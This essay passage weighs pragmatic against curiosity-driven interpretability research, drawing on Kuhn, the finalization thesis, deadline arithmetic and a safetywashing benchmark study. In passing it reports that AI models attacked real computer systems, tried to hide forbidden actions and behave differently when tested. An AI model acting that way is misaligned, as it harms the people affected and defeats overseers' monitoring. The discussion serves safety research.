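### Galileo's purpose

A few days later David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, told a workshop a story that he then published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). In the early 1600s Venetian glassmakers produced excellent lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo heard that the Dutch had invented the spyglass, so he ground his own lenses and improved the magnification from three times to 20. He showed Venice's senators ships that were still too far away to see by eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the instrument at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw craters on the Moon and the moons of Jupiter.

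A reader called Davi objected that Bau had made Galileo's curiosity sound idle, when Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope might help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. He added that he wasn't recommending "idle random musings".

The correction leaves much of Bau's argument intact, because Galileo's purpose was scientific, not practical. In the OECD's terms he was doing basic research, and a Venetian official who demanded a military benefit would have told him to use his telescope to look for ships instead. But the story is a poor argument against time limits. Galileo first noticed Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610 and worked out within about a week that they were circling the planet. He had a question that many people thought important, a new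 instrument and a quick result, so he might have done well under Google DeepMind's rules for exploratory projects. A few years later he tried to interest Spain in using the moons to find longitude at sea.

Bau also disagrees with Nanda about what interpretability is for. He accepts that detecting deception matters, but thinks the most important task is to help people keep learning and understanding in a world full of capable machines. He also values knowing what thinking is for its own sake. A theory of impact that counts only reductions in AI risk would leave out both benefits. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with more abstract scientific goals have less use for theories of impact, but still think all researchers should test their findings against something objective.

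### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave a different reply that December, speaking for himself, not the company. He defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks on practical grounds. Some dangerous possibilities, such as a model that behaves well only as part of a plan, may look exactly like good behaviour from outside. Gao compared practical methods to finding a fault in a program by printing out a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer confused. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step. He also expects researchers who know why a safety method works to better predict when it might fail on a future model.

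Gao's argument is itself a theory of impact, though only a broad one, as is usual for oriented basic research.

Gao agrees with Nanda that researchers need feedback, but thinks they can get it without a practical task. For example, they can test whether a proposed circuit, a small set of connected parts, still produces a behaviour when they disable everything else. In 2022 a well-known circuit for a simple language task contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they trained new models with very few connections to do this, so the comparison isn't direct, and nobody has shown that the approach can explain the largest models.

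Feedback of this kind can also mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that several circuits can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works doesn't prove that it causes the behaviour. One critic told Gao that full understanding was impossible, because being certain that an explanation was complete would mean ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the answer, and a large model contains far too much detail for that. The same critic still wanted ambitious research to continue, because it seemed more likely than practical work to remain useful for very different AI systems. This suggests that Gao's opponents may object more to his stated goal than to the projects he would fund.

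### When the metric takes over

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that interpretability researchers should commit to one of two aims, either learning how models work or improving some practical measure. Those who pursue both have to do the slow work of examining a model's internals while competing on the measure with people whose methods take less work. The essay argues that the projects that survive will be those that improved the measure, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

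Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a technique in which one language model describes another model's activations in ordinary words. This is very convenient for checking whether a model suspects it is being tested. But the researchers acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given description, and that the describing model might add things that aren't there. The essay concludes that the technique offers little real understanding and could also be unreliable for safety.

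This is a fair warning about the technique, but weak evidence for the general charge. The essay doesn't show that Anthropic abandoned a better way of understanding models because that approach scored badly. Researchers can also test for the possible errors by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Nanda and colleagues recommend this kind of proxy task because nobody can do well at it without learning something about the model.

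A more general risk, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they try hard to improve their scores on it. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that supports Google DeepMind's change of direction, identifies this as the change's main weakness. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and still miss a model that deceives people more carefully. They tell researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but a researcher whose next job depends on the score has a reason not to look hard.

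The demand for practical results has nevertheless spread. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that the field make usefulness a core standard for judging research. Under its proposal, researchers would define a specific problem their work should eventually help to solve, identify who would use the results, and say what those people could then do. These requirements closely resemble those of a British impact statement. Unlike Google DeepMind's rules, the paper appears to make no separate allowance for projects that begin with curiosity.

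### What the two approaches produced in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had previously worked mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully. Over the past year it has shifted to put more weight on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

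Lindsey gives two reasons that hardly existed when the team began. First, AI models, including Claude, have done things their developers didn't want, such as attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Anthropic has needed to find out why, and the team has put considerable effort into this. Second, models have become better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is a less reliable way to catch bad intentions. Lindsey therefore thinks it is more urgent to monitor their internal activity directly.

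Some of Anthropic's other work in 2026 is harder to classify. Its researchers developed the Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to estimate which words a given pattern of internal activations makes the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into groups, calculating a separate table for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produced poor readings. Their version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they describe the results as preliminary. A tool like this could help with monitoring soon or with basic science for years,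 so it may not make much sense to ask which of the two approaches deserves the credit.

After many months of open-ended research on neurons, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to cats and cars, for instance, was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. Cammarata also retrained versions of the old image model with modern design improvements, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

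The results for language models were similar. In a preliminary check of a 32-billion-parameter model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately), about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many apparently unrelated functions seem to arise as a neuron's earlier function expands during training. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

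If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years building autoencoders to untangle networks that were mostly not tangled. He calls his idea a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. But Potts argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists.

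Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire in November. They found that researchers could describe neurons concisely and predict their activity, and they compared neurons with randomly chosen directions in the activations to check that the method itself had not produced the pattern. This partly answers the complaint about hunches, but Cammarata co-wrote the paper, and knowing what individual neurons do is far from enough to explain why a model lied. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible purchase or partnership. The talks show commercial interest in the work, but not that it makes AI safer.

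Google DeepMind's rules would probably have discouraged Cammarata's project. He spent months on it and began with an old image model, which resembles today's frontier systems far less than the settings Nanda and colleagues recommend. They say such projects can be worthwhile, but would expect a particularly convincing North Star and proxy task. Cammarata's finding is a good example of potentially important science that strict rules might have prevented, but it has not yet led to a safety benefit that those rules would have prevented.

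By the end of 2026 the field had not chosen between the two approaches. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the whole field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations with different strengths. They say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures, and they list choosing faithful proxy tasks as an open problem.

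### What a few years of results can show

Comparing the disappointments of 2024 with the successes of 2025 may overstate the benefit of the change of method, because the models changed too. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that before 2025 researchers had hardly observed models behaving differently when tested, so no team could have worked on the problem earlier, however practical its attitude. Better models gave researchers better problems to study, and a team that kept its old methods would probably have found some of them too.

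The period is also too short to judge basic science fairly. Practical work shows results within months, whereas histories of older inventions show delays of nine to 30 years. Suppose interpretability researchers had finished 50 exploratory projects, each with the 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough that made such projects worthwhile in the earlier example. There would still be a 36 per cent chance that none had produced a breakthrough. If such projects never succeeded, that chance would be 100 per cent, which is less than three times as high. Someone who began with a firm opinion either way would therefore have little reason to change it after seeing 50 projects without a breakthrough.

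Recent practical successes also depend on earlier research. Steering works because models often represent a concept as a consistent direction in their activations. Researchers learned this by studying models without a particular safety problem in mind. If everyone moved to practical work now, the field could use such discoveries to produce good applied results for a few years before anyone noticed that it was making fewer new ones.

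Interpretability laboratories are well placed to collect better evidence, because their projects are short and cheap compared with drug research. Early review is worthwhile only if it lets through enough of the projects that would eventually succeed, and no laboratory seems to have published how many of these its two-week limit stops by mistake. Suppose a group of laboratories stopped 40 exploratory projects in a year and randomly chose eight of them to continue for another three months. Breakthroughs would be too rare to count, but more modest findings, such as the pattern behind the Assistant character, might be common enough. If three or four of the eight projects led to such findings, two weeks would be too short. If none did, the laboratories would have used two years of research time to learn that the limit probably wasn't causing them to miss much.

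## Whether a field without settled methods needs more direction

Interpretability's record is too short to show whether its researchers need more direction or less, so both sides also argue from the early years of older sciences. Defenders of the requirement think that a field without agreed methods needs an outside goal more than a mature field does. In AI safety, they add that time may be short, that undirected work may make AI more dangerous, and that researchers who follow their own interests may drift towards problems that don't matter.

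### Kuhn on immature science

Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), used the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement that a whole field accepts as its model for further research. Researchers who share a paradigm largely agree on which facts are worth collecting. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives the example of atomic theory. A chemist who accepts the theory will first ask about an unknown substance's molecular structure, and has little reason to care that iron and silver can look alike. The theory also gives the chemist a reason to measure the proportions by weight in which two substances react, which would seem odd to someone who had never heard of atoms.

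Kuhn argued that before a field has a paradigm, every fact that might bear on its subject seems about equally relevant, so people collect facts almost at random and mostly take what is easy to find. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon and his followers compiled histories of heat that recorded both the heat some mixtures give off, which later proved revealing, and the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated to explain at the time. Nothing counted as settled, so each writer had to start again from the foundations. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters.

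Defenders of direction can conclude that such a field needs a practical problem to help it sort its facts, and Kuhn gives them some support. He thought crafts such as medicine and metalworking had often helped new sciences begin, because craftsmen had discovered things that nobody would find by chance. He also wrote that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers in the field consider acute. One commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement quoted this remark in support of proxy tasks. However, Kuhn meant problems that the researchers themselves recognise, which may not be the ones a funder has in mind.

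Critics of the requirement can draw the opposite conclusion from the same pages. If nobody knows which facts matter, nobody can say how a fact will lead to a benefit. In the 1740s some experimenters thought that electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge. They could have explained their plan to a funder, but only by relying on a mistaken theory.

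These two conclusions conflict only if direction means a series of steps. Researchers can take a problem from outside their field without knowing how to solve it.

Kuhn also thought that mature sciences progress quickly partly because scientists can ignore society's most urgent problems, such as curing cancer, and choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Some people in AI safety take this to mean that fields with practical aims make little progress. A participant in one online discussion said that twentieth-century physicists accumulated knowledge by asking theoretical questions, while nutrition researchers, who ask directly how people should eat, have accumulated much less.

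But Kuhn was describing an advantage of fields that already have a paradigm, since the paradigm helps scientists recognise soluble problems. Nutrition also owes one of its greatest successes to an urgent problem. In the 1880s the Dutch government sent doctors to the East Indies to find the cause of beriberi, a disease that was disabling its soldiers. The government had chosen a good problem, although its doctors wrongly expected to find a bacterium. Christiaan Eijkman, who stayed on to continue the research, noticed that chickens developed a similar disease when they ate leftover white rice from the hospital, and recovered when they went back to unpolished rice. Nobody had thought of vitamins yet, and Eijkman at first suspected a poison in the rice.

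Kuhn's own career is an example on the other side. He credited his ideas partly to the "random exploration" that a fellowship at Harvard allowed him. For instance, a footnote he found by chance led him to Jean Piaget's experiments on how children understand the world. This is one more success story, and it doesn't show how often such fellowships produce useful ideas.

### The finalization thesis

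In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, working in Starnberg near Munich, extended Kuhn's account into a theory of when society can steer science. They called this steering "finalization", from the Latin *finis* (end or purpose). Böhme, Hohlfeld and colleagues later presented the theory to English readers in *Finalization in science*.

According to the theory, a science typically goes through three phases. In the exploratory phase, no theory is strong enough to determine which problem should come next, so researchers can work on almost any challenging problem, including one that outsiders bring them. Chemistry before Lavoisier and electrodynamics before Maxwell were in this phase, as were brain and cancer research in the 1970s. Whether an outside problem suits the scientists is partly luck, but a good match brings the field money and institutions.

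The second phase begins when the field acquires a strong theory. The theory's own unsolved problems then determine the order of work, and outside goals are a poor guide. In the third phase, the theory is mature and researchers could extend it in many directions, so outside goals can again help them choose.

Genetics fits this pattern fairly well. Before 1953, geneticists could take many of their problems from plant breeders and doctors. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA that year, the obvious next question was how DNA specifies proteins. An agency that wanted cheap insulin could not have got it sooner by telling biologists to skip that question. By 1978, biologists understood enough to make human insulin in bacteria, and they chose that protein to meet a medical need.

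If the thesis is right, interpretability is unusually open to outside goals now because it still lacks a basic theory. The same goals could do harm later if Gao's or Cammarata's research led to a way of explaining neural networks that most of the field accepted. Researchers could then use that theory to decide what to study next, and an evaluator who still asked every project for a safety benefit might delay the research most likely to provide one.

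The thesis caused an often bitter debate in Germany between 1976 and 1982. Some critics thought it threatened the freedom of science by inviting politicians to influence the content of theories. In the title of a 1978 article, Manfred Tietzel dismissed the debate as much ado about nothing. Philosophers objected to the idea of a mature theory. The Starnberg group's argument required some theories to be complete in a sense that mattered for policy, and the critics argued that the group had failed to show that any were. Sociologists increasingly doubted that anyone could separate a science's internal logic from outside influences.

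In practice, funders find the phases much easier to recognise afterwards. Cancer research also suggests that an exploratory field can accept an outside goal even when its funder doesn't know how to reach it. From the 1960s the US National Cancer Institute ran a large programme to find viruses that cause cancer in humans. It found few, but the methods and materials it paid for later helped scientists study HIV, which belongs to a family of viruses the programme had investigated closely.

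### Whether the benefits would arrive in time

Interpretability research may face a deadline, which neither Kuhn nor the Starnberg group had to consider. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability has to advance quickly to "mature in time to matter". He expected it to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Even *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, which defends slow research aimed at understanding, concedes that it is hard to persuade people with benefits nobody can specify when they expect powerful AI soon.

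Forecasts of powerful AI vary by decades, and a simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and has an even chance of arriving within *M* years. Research that takes *L* years to become useful will then be in time with probability

2^(−*L*/*M*).

The table uses three invented dates and assumes that exploratory research takes 20 years to become useful, while a project with a clear route to impact takes three. In the earlier invented example, the expected return was 1.5 for the project with a clear route and 2 for the exploratory project. The last column gives the return, before allowing for the deadline, that the exploratory project would need to match the project with a clear route.

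| Even chance of deadline by | Exploratory research in time | Routed research in time | Return the exploratory project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3% | 59% | 28.5 |
| 2040 | 37% | 86% | 3.5 |
| 2050 | 56% | 92% | 2.5 |

With a return of 2, the exploratory project does worse than the routed one in every row. A somewhat better exploratory project would win for someone who expects the deadline around 2050. For someone who expects it around 2030, it would have to be 19 times as good as the routed one, and hardly any evaluator could be confident of that.

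These results depend heavily on the 20-year delay. Delays measured in older sciences include time when nobody needed the finding, whereas many people are already looking for anything that might make AI safer. If exploratory research took six years instead of 20, it would need a return of only 2.5, even with the 2030 deadline.

The model also makes two questionable assumptions: that late research is worthless and that routed research helps if it arrives in time. People may still need to understand AI systems long after the first very powerful ones appear. If Ngo is right that practical fixes reduce the risk only with luck, finishing them by 2030 is less of an advantage than the table suggests. Shah expects these fixes to reduce the risk substantially, so the deadline gives him a much stronger reason to prefer them.

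### If AI speeds up research

AI could also shorten the delays. If it doubled the speed of exploratory research, a 20-year delay would shrink to ten years. But if it also halved the time left before the deadline, *L*/*M* would stay the same, and so would the chance of being in time. Exploratory safety research benefits only if AI speeds it up more than it speeds up progress towards dangerous systems.

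The strength of the deadline argument depends partly on which kinds of research AI is good at. If AI mainly speeds up tasks that are already specified, such as raising a model's score on a test, it will bring the deadline closer without helping exploratory research as much, and the argument will get stronger. If AI also becomes good at open-ended research, a safety researcher with a promising but unfinished idea might be able to give it to an AI and get an answer in weeks.

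### Whether curiosity makes AI more dangerous

Undirected research that arrives in time can still do harm. When Ngo objected that thinking about impact steers people away from important science, another commenter, evidently Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency, asked whether curiosity wasn't also what "got humanity into its current mess". Dai thought curiosity had been the main cause of progress in AI until commercial motives took over a few years ago. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and had doubts about some of his own past interests, including early cryptocurrency.

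Ngo blamed measurement instead. In his view, AI researchers in the field's first few decades were trying to understand thinking, and deep learning took over when the field put that aside to improve scores that were easy to measure. He admitted that people can always invent such explanations afterwards. He suggested checking whether critics had originally held deep learning back by complaining that it explained little about the mind. He suspected they had, but hadn't looked it up.

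The history partly supports both of them. A few researchers worked on neural networks for decades, often because they wanted to know how brains learn. Most of the field joined them only after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Dai and Ngo also disagreed about how much to rely on foresight. Dai thinks good strategy in a fast-changing world requires a lot of reasoning about consequences. He argued that relying on good character and habit probably worked better when the world changed slowly and people had time to correct their mistakes. But he conceded that people are very bad at reasoning about consequences, and Ngo replied that people who are bad at something should generally choose strategies that don't depend on it. If Dai is right on both points, researchers need theories of impact but will often get them wrong.

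Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gives another reason to be careful with theories of impact. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and politicians understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until somebody solves it. Solving a legible problem may therefore bring forward the release of powerful AI, which leaves less time to work on illegible ones. Researchers can most easily describe a convincing route to impact for legible problems, so an evaluator who preferred convincing routes would tend to choose the projects that Dai considers least valuable and possibly harmful.

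There is good evidence that interpretability research can make AI more capable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives several examples, which he regards as successes. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way of seeing which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to design a record-breaking image classifier. Later researchers discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. The discovery helped others design better models of a different type. But nobody seems to have measured whether such improvements brought powerful AI any closer, and a few useful ideas may make little difference in an industry with so many researchers.

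Even a small acceleration of dangerous AI could matter, however. Suppose all safety research produces benefits worth 120 units a year, and an interpretability project produces 5 units. If the project also brings dangerous AI forward by a month, the field loses a month of work, worth 10 units, and the project does more harm than good. If it has only a one in four chance of doing so, the expected loss is 2.5 units and the project is still worthwhile. Estimating that chance is at least as hard as predicting the benefit.

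A theory of impact also offers little protection against this kind of harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, had a clear theory of impact. Some of its developers hoped it would help AI systems do what people actually want. But it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped start the commercial race that many safety researchers now fear. Ngo says he can't tell whether this research has done more good or harm.

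### Pragmatic AI Safety

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made capabilities externalities central to Pragmatic AI Safety, their 2022 essay series. They wanted researchers to look for projects that might have very large effects but would not speed up AI in general. They thought this was easy in more than a dozen areas of research. In their view, safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities. By this standard, a method achieves little if it reduces a model's harmful answers only by making the model better at everything.

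Hendrycks and Woodside advised researchers choosing problems in an immature field to avoid areas that have confused people for a long time and areas where others have already made the easy discoveries. They recommended working in between, where someone can bring order to part of a confused subject. One way to do this is to invent a measure, since without one it is hard to know whether research is making progress. A measure gives research direction without requiring an application or a route to one, but Google DeepMind's experience with autoencoders shows that researchers can spend a long time improving the wrong measure. Hendrycks and Woodside also suggested keeping a list of ideas that don't work yet and checking it from time to time.

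Hendrycks remains critical of interpretability. Commenting on Google DeepMind's announcement in December 2025, he thanked Nanda for being open about the change when most people "pivot quietly". He said he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left it out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems. He thought its disappointments had been entirely foreseeable and that safety researchers should reflect on their "genius worship culture".

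In that comment, he complained that the field had dominated for years without good reason, not that it made AI more capable. In the same discussion, Ngo named mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it means to have and pursue goals) as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. When experienced researchers disagree this much about an entire branch of the field, a few paragraphs from an applicant are unlikely to settle whether a single project will help or harm.

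### Drifting towards irrelevant problems

Researchers can also waste time without doing any harm. The participant who contrasted physics with nutrition gave virology as an example of a field led astray by curiosity. In that account, virologists were curious about questions they could answer with molecular biology and neglected how viruses spread through the air, a question that requires other methods and is one of the most important in a pandemic.

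In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues similarly worry that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas. They describe their two-week limit as a check-in, at which people who have new ideas or see signs of progress can decide to continue. They mainly want to stop people from continuing by default.

Requiring a route to impact is a sensible safeguard against drift only if researchers can tell which problems are relevant, and in an immature field they often can't. Nanda and colleagues suggest that people who expect future AI to be very different should favour topics that have stayed relevant for years and across different kinds of network. Their example was superposition, which Cammarata questioned less than a year later. He may be wrong, but superposition now looks like a less safe choice than it did.

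Worrying about relevance can also make it harder to work. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that after the Second World War he felt he had to work on something important and found he couldn't work at all. He recovered by deciding to do physics for fun, beginning with the wobble of a plate that someone had thrown in a cafeteria. Feynman was exceptional, but other researchers can get stuck in the same way.

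Directed research can drift too. Ngo gave the example of work to stop models from behaving differently when they are tested. This work could help engineers fix models, but he fears it could turn into producing better evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Persuading them may be worthwhile, but it is a different goal from making models safer, and a project could move from one to the other while its theory of impact stayed the same.

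### Setting a problem without demanding a route

All three worries are reasons to care what researchers work on, but they are much weaker reasons to require a chain of steps in advance. A funder can set a problem and leave the method open, as the Dutch government did with beriberi. The imaginary team that wants to clean polluted soil could state its problem on the first day, even if finding a method took years.

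In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea to within half a degree. It did not specify a method, and it let its commissioners advance money to people with promising ideas. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built a watch that met the standard on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62. Astronomers among the commissioners still had doubts, and Harrison did not receive the last of his money until 1773. If Parliament had required a credible route in advance, those experts would have judged it.

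Google DeepMind's team allows something similar on a smaller scale. A researcher can choose a hard problem, try one approach for two weeks and, if it fails, try another. Nanda and colleagues don't regard this as giving up on hard problems.

When Parliament offered a prize for finding longitude at sea, a ship's captain could check whether a method worked. In AI safety, nobody can yet test whether a technique would reveal the intentions of a system more capable than any that exists. A funder who sets a problem must therefore choose something else to test in the meantime, and may choose badly. Setting problems also does little to help researchers like Darwin, whose most important work may not answer any question a funder has thought to ask.

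A researcher who keeps a problem in view is less likely to drift into unrelated work, but may still need 20 years to solve it. A funder who expects powerful AI by 2030 could reasonably prefer problems on which researchers might see results in two or three years, and would still not need to know the steps in advance.

Setting a problem doesn't prevent harm either, because the solution may make AI more capable. The participant who criticised virologists proposed requiring a theory of change only for research that might significantly advance AI capabilities. Other curiosity-driven work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would receive decent funding without one, though some researchers should still start from a theory of change when choosing problems. The participant based this rule on virology, where researchers would have to justify making a virus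 more dangerous in order to study it, but wouldn't have to justify studying harmless questions.

This rule requires an explanation where a mistake would do the most harm and exempts most exploratory research. It should work fairly well for projects that deliberately make AI systems more powerful, because their purpose is obvious from the proposal, but it would miss many that do so by accident. The researchers who discovered induction heads were trying to explain how existing models work, and a reviewer could easily have judged their project harmless. If scientists often can't foresee the benefits of basic research, they will often fail to foresee its dangers too, so a funder that relied on this rule would also need to review results before publication.

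## How to judge exploratory safety work without a route to impact

A funder that doesn't require exploratory projects to give a route to impact still has to keep out safety-washing, and almost any applicant can claim to be exploring. Two hypothetical proposals show why a route to impact is a poor way to tell exploratory safety work from safety-washing, and what an evaluator might ask about instead.

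### Two invented proposals

In the relapse study, two researchers have noticed a language model make a mistake in a long calculation, correct it, and then use the wrong number again 20 steps later. They want to know why the correction doesn't last, so they plan to collect 300 of these relapses and look for traces of the wrong number in the model's internal activity. When asked for a route to impact, they write that they don't yet know how the answer will be useful.

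In the long-task project, a start-up wants to train a model on people's ratings of its work so that the model can follow complicated instructions for hours without losing track. The start-up says in its application that AI systems cause accidents when they misunderstand people, and that models can learn what people want from ratings. It says developers will adopt the method because customers like the results, so there will be fewer accidents. It also promises a higher score on a popular alignment benchmark, a standard test of how well models do what people want.

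A reviewer who requires a route to impact has to reject the relapse study and can easily approve the long-task project. The start-up's application may be entirely sincere, unlike the embellished statements that British academics described. But the project would mainly produce a more capable product, which customers would probably have paid for without a safety grant. A model that can work alone for hours can also do more damage if it is pursuing the wrong goal.

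### Other questions an evaluator could ask

The table shows how the two proposals might answer five other questions.

| Question | Relapse study | Long-task project |
|---|---|---|
| Would a sceptic agree that the question matters? | Perhaps | Yes |
| Does the work make a prediction that could prove wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a set date for review? | Yes, after three months | Yes, after three months |
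| Would it mainly make models more capable? | Probably not | Yes |
| What has the group's past exploration led to? | Nothing yet, because both researchers are new | Two successful products |

A reviewer who simply counted good answers would still choose the long-task project. Only the question about capabilities clearly favours the relapse study.

A sceptic will agree that AI systems should understand instructions, but the funder learns little from this about whether the start-up's work is needed. The choice of sceptic also matters, since Hendrycks and Ngo disagree about the whole of mechanistic interpretability. Asking what the sceptic would do differently after each possible result may help. For example, if the old number is still represented inside the model, a correction that users can read may not have changed what the model will do next, and people who rely on such corrections would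 want to know that.

The relapse researchers predict that removing the trace of the old number will reduce relapses more than removing a random pattern of the same size. The start-up predicts that its score will rise by ten points. Both predictions could turn out to be wrong, and the start-up's is easier to check. This question therefore helps a funder identify vague projects but not irrelevant ones. Some researchers also need to explore for a month or two before they can predict anything, so a funder could ask for the prediction at the first review rather than in the application.

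Setting a review date (time-boxing) limits how much a funder loses on a bad project. It doesn't help the funder choose which projects to fund, and at the review the start-up will probably have a better graph of its progress.

The question about capabilities separates the two proposals correctly, but it requires a forecast that could be wrong. Engineers might use the relapse study's results to build models that calculate more reliably. Real grants can also advance both safety and capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) describes a project by the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli on a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. They hope this will make models easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance.

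A group's record is the hardest of the five to use fairly. If each exploration has a one in five chance of leading somewhere, about 11 per cent of equally good researchers will have no successes after ten attempts. Newcomers have no record at all. Even sympathetic colleagues find failed exploration hard to judge. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, thanked people who had pursued ambitious safety research that didn't work out, but decided against listing them because choosing whom to include would have taken too much analysis. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that he would rather praise only directions that had seemed worth pursuing beforehand. A funder could apply the same standard by reading a group's old proposals and notes, and asking whether the work was worth trying at the time and what its failure ruled out.

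### Whether a safety score only follows capability

When an applicant promises a higher score on a safety benchmark, reviewers can measure whether such scores merely rise as models become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for doing this. Hendrycks, one of the researchers, had earlier advised that safety research should improve safety relative to capabilities, and the method provides a way to measure that.

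They took the scores of several dozen language models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in all 12 tests, so they used it as a general capabilities score.

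Finally, they ranked the chat models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if the orders are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capabilities score |
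|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising expert models | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

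An ordinary capability test in this study must have had a correlation of roughly 84 per cent (the square root of 71 per cent) with the combined score, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability almost as closely as tests designed to measure it. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted its scores on these two benchmarks about equally well. A company could have trained a larger model, improved both scores and advertised the result as progress on safety.

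Nobody could have reliably told from the benchmarks' descriptions which ones followed capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that the accompanying text leaves open and others that it answers. Scores on the open questions had a correlation of −37 per cent with capability, while scores on the others, which mostly test reading, had a correlation of 77 per cent. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented results on the second set as evidence of safety. They also set out plausible arguments for and against several areas of safety research, and found that such arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks followed capability. A theory of impact is an argument of this kind, so their finding is a good reason not to judge exploratory work solely by how fluent its theory of impact is.

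A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would also have a correlation near zero. The models in the study ranged from very small to fairly large, which tends to raise correlations, so the correlations might be lower among models of similar ability. Because all of the models are now more than two years old, a funder should recalculate the figures with current ones before using them against an applicant.

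The underlying complaint is still current. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, in which the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences describes its programme, calls many of today's safety tests "brittle, highly correlated, or easy to 'train to'".

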